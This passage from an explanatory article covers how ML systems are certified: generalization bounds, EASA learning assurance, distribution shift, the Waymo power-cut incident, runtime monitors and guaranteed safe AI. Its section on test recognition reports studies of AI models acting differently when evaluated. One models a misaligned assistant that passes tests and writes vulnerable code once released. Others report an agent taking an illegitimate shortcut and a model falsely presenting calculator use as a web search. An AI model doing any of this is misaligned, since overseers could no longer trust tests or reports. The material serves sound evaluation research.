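Bounds for an entire language model are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the features active inside it, about 24,000 in the small language model GPT-2, instead of by its parameters. The error here is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token, so lower is better:

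| Model | Random guessing | Guaranteed, with 200,000 samples | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 14.84 | 7.37 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 13.60 | 6.43 |

A bound of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000, and its measured performance is equivalent to guessing among 165. The guarantee therefore shows little more than that the model has learned something. With 32,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 was 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

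Developers who choose a prompt without changing the weights have far fewer candidates to account for, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts can still make bounds vacuous when data are scarce. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt takes 332 bits to specify, which gives a bound of 1.08 on the generalization gap for 100 examples. The remedy is to favor likelier prompts in advance. If the chosen prompt is ordinary English that a language model can encode in 60 bits, the bound falls to 0.47, which is no longer vacuous but is still too large for a safety claim.

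### How a good average can hide certain failure

In these bounds for classifiers, R is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Bensalem and colleagues note that this is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. Engineers can therefore use a generalization bound directly in an ordinary reliability calculation. They also note that better training cannot remove all error, because no classifier can agree with two people who label the same image differently.

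Suppose a network detects pedestrians for a car. One pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and the network misses every one of them. It also misses one in 1,000 of the others. Its average error is 0.2%, so a test on 10,000 random pedestrians will find about 20 misses. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the average error, which the tester can correctly certify. A network that misses 0.2% of all pedestrians, with or without wheelchairs, would get the same certificate.

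If a group makes up a share p of the inputs and the average error is at most ε, the error within the group can be as high as ε/p. For the wheelchair users this is 0.014/0.001 = 14, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. The system could fail every time on any group that makes up 1.4% of pedestrians or less, and half the time on a group twice that size, without violating the certificate.

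Testing a known group separately solves this problem. If the network detects 300 randomly chosen wheelchair users without a miss, its error rate for wheelchair users is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But somebody has to think of the group first, and the number of tests increases with the number of groups. Showing an error rate of at most 1% in each of 1,000 groups, with 95% confidence overall, takes nearly 1,000 tests per group without a miss, or about a million in total. If the groups are all the combinations of ten factors with five values each, it takes about 19 billion tests, and each further five-value factor multiplies that number by slightly more than five. As the groups get smaller, the statistical claim approaches the universal one, and the number of tests again grows exponentially with the number of factors.

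Condurache, who worked at the car supplier Bosch, argues that engineers should nonetheless organise the safety case for machine learning around generalization. Most of the usual concerns correspond to a quantity in the bounds. For instance, wrong labels distort the measured error, and rare events require a larger sample. Condurache recommends collecting data throughout a system's life, especially cases that the model handles badly. This would eventually add wheelchair users to the data, but only after the network had missed some and somebody had noticed.

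Measuring safety by average performance on a distribution works best when all errors are about equally serious. In driving or flying, the serious errors may be concentrated in the situations that contribute least to the average.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers who write conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. Nobody can do this for a trained weight. The European regulator EASA therefore proposed "learning assurance", which shifts scrutiny to the data and the training process. In its 2021 guidance, EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (Aviation Today, 2021).

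The idea came from EASA's joint work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. In March 2020 they published a first report on whether neural networks could come with performance guarantees and whether existing guidance could apply to them. A second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021.

The second issue of the concept paper by EASA, from March 2024, turns learning assurance into numbered objectives. Several of them match the conditions behind the bounds:

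| What the applicant has to do | What this contributes |
|---|---|
| State generalization bounds in numbers, then check them on test data | A limit on average error |
| Keep all test examples out of the training and validation data | The model does not depend on the test |
| Confirm that the system cannot learn while in use | The certified model is the one that flies |
| Analyse how changes in the training data affect the result | Evidence that training is repeatable |
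| Evaluate performance for all pairs of operating-condition parameters | Some protection against weaknesses hidden in the average |

EASA warns that changing a model after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, so the applicant would need a new one. This is the same problem as with the 1,000 coin-tossing programs. The requirement for pairs is the same as that of a covering array of strength two, so tests that meet it could miss a network that fails only when fog, night and a wet runway combine.

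The concept paper presents the VC bound as one way to meet the first objective, but cites the 2020 report's finding that for large models such bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it suggests bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity, the simplest of which is Hoeffding's inequality. An applicant who follows this advice states the bound and checks it on test data in more or less the same step.

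EASA leaves applicants to define acceptable levels for most of these measures, depending on the use. Test-set bounds can support only modest levels. With 10,000 independent images, the gap is 1.2 percentage points. If the images instead come from 100 landing approaches, and the network tends to get all the images of an approach right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000 and the gap is about 12 points. Critical aircraft functions must fail less than once in a billion hours, so such a bound can be only part of the evidence for them.

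EASA also asks for tests with sensor noise, bad weather, inputs from outside the intended conditions and deliberately misleading inputs. It considers formal proofs promising for this purpose but notes that they still appear limited to local evaluations, like the boxes around single test images.

The guidance left several methods open pending results from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine-learning applications. It already mentions some of the project's tools for checking whether data are representative. One uses entropy, a measure of variety, to find regions of the data so complex that the samples probably do not represent them well. Another compares the training set with the test set example by example. This can confirm that the two sets are alike, but it will not reveal a kind of runway that is missing from both.

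### The state of the aviation rules in 2026

EASA's learning-assurance objectives are still guidance. On 10 November 2025, the agency published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The public could comment until March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments by 10 September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

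The guidance is also expanding to systems that are harder to test. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during operation.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed it as under development.

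For a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) drew up questions that an authority might ask an applicant. One is how the applicant has verified that the model performs well enough and meets "generalisation and robustness properties". EASA did not suggest what number would be good enough.

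## When inputs in use differ from inputs in testing

The rule of three, Hoeffding's inequality and the PAC-Bayes bounds all assume that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, the limits these methods place on the failure rate are no longer guaranteed, even if the tester did everything right.

### How much a shift can add

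Test inputs follow a distribution D, and inputs in use follow a distribution D′. The total variation distance between them, TV(D, D′), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If 1% of test drives and 2% of drives in use take place in rain, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.01.

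The inputs on which the system fails are one such set, so their probability in use can exceed their probability in testing by at most the distance. With R for the failure rate in testing and R′ for the rate in use,

R′ ≤ R + TV(D, D′).

If the tested rate is one in a million and the distance is 1%, the limit on the failure rate in use is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, about 10,000 times the tested rate. A system used a million times a day could fail about 10,000 times a day instead of once. Further testing barely helps, because the limit would still be 1% even if the tested rate were zero. To certify a rate of two in a million, the tester would have to show that the distance is at most one in a million.

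This limit is the best one possible if the distance is all that the tester knows. If 1% of the drives in use take place in snow, and no test drive did, the car may fail on every one of them. More rain is less serious. In the rain example, no kind of drive becomes more than twice as common, so the failure rate can at most double, to two in a million. In general, if no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing,

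R′ ≤ k · R.

A 1% shift in inputs can be almost harmless or disastrous, depending on whether it changes the mix of familiar inputs or introduces new ones.

Both limits also assume that the right answer to each input stays the same, but a new tax schedule changes the right answers for a network that computes taxes.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

A tester could collect a sample of inputs from use and compare it with the test inputs. If each input is a single number, such as a car's speed, two histograms are enough. If the inputs are photographs, two samples of 10,000 will normally have no image in common, even if the same camera took them all on the same day, so a direct comparison would give a distance of 1. The tester therefore has to group similar inputs into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs.

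Suppose a tester classes each of the 3,072 values in a small image as "dark" or "bright", which gives 2^3072 cells. Suppose also that the test images are spread evenly over all the cells, while the images in use fall only into a randomly chosen half of them. The distance is then 0.5, which is large, but the tester cannot tell the two samples apart until some cell comes up twice. The first repeat takes about 2^1536 samples, or 10^462, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. Real images are much less spread out, but a tester who relies on their structure needs evidence of that structure.

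A more practical method is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use. If it labels as tests a share a of the test inputs and a share b of the inputs in use, the distance between the two distributions is at least a − b. This is only a lower limit, as the steepest slope between tested points is for the Lipschitz constant. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the two distributions may match, or the classifier may be poor. Even with the best possible classifier, ruling out a distance of one in a million could take on the order of a trillion inputs, because of random error in a and b.

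### Reweighting old tests

A tester who knows how the input distribution has changed from D in testing to D′ in use can reuse old results by weighting each one by D′(x)/D(x), as in importance sampling. Wiesbrock's accuracy figure for the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany is a simple case. This works if the tester knows the mix and if the cats in use look like those in the test. It doesn't work for rabbits, because the test included none and there are no results to reweight.

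Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few results with large weights. Suppose 1% of 10,000 test drives took place in winter, but half of the drives in use will. Each winter drive gets a weight of 50 and each other drive about 0.5. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of tests by the average squared weight, which is about 25 here. The 10,000 drives therefore give about as much precision as 400 drawn from the new distribution.

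In high dimensions, the weights become extreme even when each input changes only slightly. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. With five inputs, the average squared weight is e^0.05, or 1.05, and the tester in effect loses about 5% of the sample. With 3,072 inputs it is e^30.72, and 20 trillion tests are worth about one. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the loss would be different, but the tester could not calculate the weights without knowing how the pixels depend on each other.

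### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also try to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the system. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. If the score is above a threshold, a fallback takes over, such as a human operator or an emergency stop. If the detector caught every unfamiliar input, the system would handle only the kinds of input it was tested on.

Suppose that 1% of inputs in use are unfamiliar, and that the detector misses 5% of these. The system may fail on every input the detector misses, which would be five failures in 10,000 uses, or 500 times a tested rate of one in a million. To bring this down to one in a million, the detector may miss at most one unfamiliar input in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 unfamiliar inputs without a miss, randomly sampled from those that will turn up in use. Nobody has such a sample in advance,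 so developers use stand-ins, such as pictures from a different collection, and assume that a detector that catches these will catch the real ones.

The detector's measure of unfamiliarity may also be wrong. One method is to train a model of how probable each image is and flag the improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. One reason is that typical inputs in high dimensions are not the most probable ones. If 3,072 values vary independently with normal distributions, the most probable image has every value at its average, which makes it flat and featureless. Nearly all random images lie about 55 standard deviations away from it, so a detector that flags only improbable images would miss the flat one.

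A fallback also needs enough capacity for everything the detector sends to it, because an unusual condition can leave many vehicles needing help at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and by 23 December had announced a software update for the whole fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

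The company gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The update gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively.

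The premise that failed most clearly was independence, because how quickly a car got an answer depended on how many other cars were requesting one. Waymo's earlier driving was also unrepresentative, since dark traffic lights were far more common that day than usual, but the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle most dark lights one at a time. Coverage was not the main problem, because Waymo had foreseen dark lights and designed a response to them.

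Suppose a company can answer ten requests a minute from its robotaxis and normally gets two. Every car gets an answer almost at once. If an outage raises requests to 12 a minute, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to answer. A test of one car at one traffic light without power would not reveal this backlog. Waiting cars also block others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that this may be hard to resolve if the operator treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

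An average failure rate does not distinguish between scattered failures and simultaneous ones. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck on any given day. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck per day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. If they only get stuck in a citywide emergency that stops all of them and happens on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 are stuck at once about every three years.

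The tester also has less evidence than the number of car-days suggests, because cars in the same city face the same emergencies. After 300 days without a stuck car, this fleet has 300,000 car-days but only 300 independent days. The rule of three therefore gives a limit of 1%, compared with 1 in 100,000 if every car-day were independent. There is a 74% chance that no emergency happens in those 300 days.

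Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is not evidence against such failures, because a car that stops in an intersection usually hasn't crashed. The update for power cuts also did not prepare the fleet for other conditions that affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

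A few days later, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service before more storms arrived, Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Stopping in advance keeps the inputs in use closer to the tested ones without a detector in the car, but it requires somebody to foresee the condition, which is possible with a storm but not with a fire at a substation.

### When the system can tell a test from use

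A system may also behave differently in use because it recognises when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers wanted to prevent fast replication but measured it only in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others.

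In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) take both examples as warnings for AI. They use a simple model of an AI coding assistant to show how recognizing a test affects the evidence it provides. A company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no deliberately vulnerable code, releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to write vulnerable code once released. Before the tests, the company considers the two equally likely.

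The naive calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code on a random 1% of inputs, in tests and in use alike. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

while an aligned assistant always passes. After a clean record, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 23,000.

A misaligned assistant that recognises every test can behave well in all of them and still write vulnerable code in use. Its chance of passing is then 1, the same as an aligned assistant's, so a clean record leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The factor of 23,000 falls to 1, and a million tests would be no better than 1,000. The limit from the total variation distance gives the same result. If the system can always tell tests from use, the distance between them is 1, so even a tested failure rate of zero allows failure on every use.

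Tests keep some value if the assistant cannot tell them from use at all. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned assistant that chooses how often to write vulnerable code, knowing that one detected case prevents its release. In the simplest version, where it gains nothing from secure code, its best rate is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if released, produces about ten pieces of vulnerable code in 10,000 uses.

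| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Odds of misalignment after passing | Vulnerable code in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 1 to 23,000 | about 100 |
| chooses its rate but cannot recognise tests | 37% | 1 to 2.7 | about 10 |
| recognises every test | 100% | 1 to 1 | up to 10,000 |

In the middle row, the tests provide only weak evidence that the assistant is aligned, but they keep its failure rate low. This agrees with the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests, whatever the system's motives. The table also assumes that the company notices all vulnerable code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that tests cannot discourage harm that the evaluator fails to detect.

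A real evaluator will not know which row applies. Let s be the evaluator's probability that a misaligned assistant would recognise every test, and assume the naive model holds if it would not. A misaligned assistant then has at least probability s of passing every test, so the odds of misalignment cannot fall below s to 1, no matter how many tests the assistant passes. If s is 10%, the odds cannot fall below 1 to 10. For them to reach 1 to 20,000, s would have to be at most 0.005%.

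Partial recognition is harder to analyse. Kovařík and colleagues show that whether more tests help depends on whether the revealing signs are in the tests or in real use. If some inputs in use could never appear in a test, even an unlimited number of clean tests may give no information about what the system does on those inputs.

### Do current models behave differently in tests?

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Suspicion invalidates a test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

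Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when observed. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. Models may therefore do badly because they misunderstand a test's purpose, in which case the measured failure rate is also wrong, but it is too high, which is the safer error.

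A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests the opposite. The task offered an obvious illegitimate shortcut, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may also be compatible, because the added line announced a test and also hinted at what it measured.

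### Making tests look like use

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a new one. When they asked a language model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

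These figures give lower limits on the total variation distance. For the traditional tests, the distance is at least 0.93, so a failure rate measured on them puts practically no limit on the failure rate in use. For the simulated conversations, the lower limit is only about 0.003, but the distance could be much larger, since a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against what happened after release. Most of the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used the web browser as a calculator and falsely presented this as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers, compared with a predicted 1.7. Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. Without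 those differences, changes in what users asked would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. The shift from one release to the next was therefore fairly mild, more in degree than in kind.

The forecasts were somewhat less accurate with older data, off by a factor of 2.44 on average for public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. The method can detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations, a rate far too high to tolerate for a catastrophic failure.

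Agents that run programs and change files are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a model asked to pick the real run out of two chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some difference between test and use still remains for the most dangerous situations, because the test has to be safe.

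### Evidence from use and from inside the model

Evidence from actual use avoids the problem of realism because it comes from the right distribution, at least until that distribution changes again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of released models alongside fixed tests, simulation and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and describes where each falls short. Relying on monitoring exposes users to the failures, so it suits frequent, minor failures better than failures that must never happen. Somebody also has to notice the failures, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

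Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These could tell test prompts from real ones, which suggests that the model represents the difference internally, and they classified existing tests for deception as test-like. Testers can therefore use such classifiers to find unrealistic tests even if the model never mentions being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they have recognised a test, so checking their written reasoning alone may not be enough.

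A tester can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* first trained a model to behave differently in tests, then changed its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it would in use. The experimenters knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained the model to have it. For an ordinary model, the tester has to assume that the change removes every way the model could recognise a test.

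Test results can be hard to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's internal measurements, in which recognition of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot adjust the test results to account for it.

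Kovařík and colleagues add that a capable system might also learn to make evidence from its internals less informative, though they think this may be harder than passing an ordinary test. Even so, such evidence bears directly on s, unlike additional tests. An evaluator who can justify lowering s from 10% to 1% improves the best achievable odds of misalignment from 1:10 to 1:100.

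## Certifying a monitor or an output instead of the whole system

A driving system that reads camera images has thousands of inputs, but whether the car can avoid hitting the one in front depends mainly on three numbers: the gap between the cars and their two speeds. Engineers can use this difference to avoid much of the exponential work of certification. They prove something about a smaller object, such as a component that checks the system's actions or a single output, and leave the complex system itself uncertified.

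### A simple controller in reserve

A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks each action of a complex system and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. In a well-known design called Simplex, the monitor chooses between two controllers. One performs well but is hard to verify, perhaps because it contains neural networks. The other is simple and conservative. Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, describe how the design works:

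1. The designer defines a safe region, a set of states that excludes collisions and other failures.
2. Within it, the designer finds a recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe.
3. The complex controller runs while the machine is inside the recovery region. At the boundary, the simple controller takes over.

The proof concerns only the simple controller and the boundary. It holds whatever the complex controller does, so nobody has to assume that the complex controller's good behaviour generalizes. Similarly, a second controller on the Boeing 777, derived from the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

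The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a variant known as black-box Simplex, in which the monitor checks only that the simple controller could still recover after the next step or two, so it doesn't have to predict a whole journey.

Simplex needs a safe fallback. A car can usually brake to a stop, although Waymo's stopped cars blocked intersections in San Francisco. An aircraft needs a second controller that can fly it. The boundary also has to be correct. The safety filters that Givens and colleagues tested used a learned boundary that had not been proven correct, and some collisions still happened.

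### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that a monitor can enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop in time, even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can and the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts.

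Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's reaction time and a its maximum acceleration. Let b be the braking that the rear car can guarantee, and B the hardest braking of which the front car is capable. The safe distance is then

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

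Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres,

which is about 2.6 seconds of driving. With a larger gap, the rear car may do anything within its limits. With a smaller one, it must brake at b or harder.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The proof compares where the rear car would stop if it braked at b with where the front car would stop if it braked at B. The front car's stopping point never moves backwards, because the car cannot brake harder than B. The rear car's stopping point can move forwards only until the car reacts, and the formula leaves room for that, so it never passes the front car's. The cars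 therefore cannot collide, because if they touched while the rear car was faster, its greater speed and weaker braking would put its stopping point past the front car's.

This argument covers every combination of gap and speeds without any tests. Strauss and Mitsch also translated the verified rules into Python code using a method that preserves the proof. During driving, their monitor checks whether the cars still move as the model assumes.

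The proof does not show that the numbers in the formula are right. Changing one premise at a time gives:

| Premise | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The values above | 79 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react | 103 m |
| The rear car can only brake at 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| The front car hits a parked lorry and stops at once | 135 m |

If the rear car keeps 79 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 34 km/h without breaking the rule. Setting every value for the worst case would avoid this, but the car would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep moving into them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the values.

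RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, not that it is never in one, because a car with other vehicles on every side cannot prevent all of them from hitting it. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* lists further assumptions, including that other drivers obey the law, that no pedestrian jumps into the road away from a crossing, and that the sensors are correct. A proof that the car is never to blame does not limit how often it crashes, because that also depends on how often other people break the rules.

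### Generalization returns through perception

The safe-distance formula uses the gap between the cars and both their speeds, but the car has to estimate the gap and the other car's speed from sensor data, usually with a neural network. If the network estimates the gap at 100 metres when it is really 50, the monitor allows the car to keep going. The proof is still correct, but it assumes accurate inputs, so it does not guarantee safety in this case.

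Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing perception separately, on recorded data. Their target is at most one death per billion hours of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles on the road to demonstrate. Unlike road miles, recordings can be reused after the planning software changes, as long as the change doesn't greatly alter what the sensors see. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough if separate sensor systems check each other.

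By the rule of three, if each of two systems makes no dangerous mistake in 100,000 hours, each makes such mistakes at a rate of at most about 3 in 100,000 per hour. If their mistakes are independent, both fail in the same hour at most about once in a billion hours. This saving depends entirely on the mistakes being independent. Fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner together, just as Littlewood and Strigini's hard inputs caused two separately written programs to fail.

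Chow and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own, simpler perception can't meet three necessary requirements at once. It should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is danger, and prevent collisions in a wide range of normal conditions. Automatic emergency braking is simple but sometimes brakes too late. RSS can meet the other two requirements, but it depends on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

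A simple monitor can mistake snow for an obstacle. A laser scanner measures distance by reflection, and snowflakes reflect its beams. A monitor that brakes whenever 10% of the readings are close will brake for snow on an empty road, and may still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams. Raising the threshold to 90% would make it miss much more. Separating snow from obstacles takes complicated software, which would make the monitor hard to verify.

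### Making the main controller supply the evidence

Certified control, which Chow and colleagues developed, leaves the complicated work to the main controller but requires it to justify each action to a monitor. The controller sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if needed, a statement of what the readings show. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but not alter them. The monitor only has to check the evidence, which is usually much easier than finding it.

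To continue straight, the controller selects laser readings that reach beyond the car's stopping distance. Each one is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam up to that point. The monitor checks that the readings span the lane and leave no gap wider than a set limit. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the readings from it, the remaining readings leave too wide a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

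Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when there was only confetti ahead and rejected it when the researchers deliberately made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor has 82 lines of code and the controller has 2,231. The verified operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years to prove correct by hand. At that rate, proving the monitor correct would take one person about three months, compared with about six years for the controller.

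The laser certificate relies on the physics of light more than on generalization from examples, but it establishes only a narrow claim. With one of the settings in the experiment, it rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. That includes a car but not a motorcycle. It can miss a thin horizontal bar that fits between two rows of beams, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock because both leave the same gap. It also does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the lane a moment later.

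Chow and colleagues consider camera evidence for lane markings less trustworthy, because a lane is a social convention and no physical law connects bright pixels to it. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed image, but sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. The researchers therefore added a check that laser readings place the line on the ground, though the software that locates the ground is unverified.

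### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois accept that perception makes errors and prove how much error the rest of the system can tolerate. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If it is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the reading 5 below the limit never speeds. A perception contract states such a range of error. The argument then has two parts:

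- a proof that the vehicle is safe whenever the perception error stays within the range
- a statistical estimate of how often the error does stay within it

In the following-distance example, suppose the contract allows an error of 5 metres in the gap and 1 m/s in the front car's speed. A front car that appears to travel at 30 m/s may be travelling at 29, which adds 3.7 metres to the safe distance. The possible error in the gap adds another 5 metres, so the car has to measure a gap of at least 88 metres instead of 79.

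The second part is an ordinary statistical claim. If the error stays in range for 30,000 independent random images, we can be 95% confident that it leaves the range on at most one image in 10,000. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 an hour, so this limit allows three or four violations per hour. Most would be harmless, because the car in front rarely brakes hard at that moment. But showing that dangerous violations happen less than once in ten million hours again takes an enormous amount of data.

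A perception contract therefore removes the need to generalize between tested points for the vehicle's motion. Perception still requires generalizing from a sample to a distribution, and assuming that the distribution stays the same. The gain is still large, because engineers can concentrate their testing on one measurable quantity, and the proof specifies how accurate it has to be. Mitra's team has applied the method to lane tracking and aircraft landing, and the company Sierra Nevada has tested it for landing drones on an aircraft carrier.

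### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
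- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

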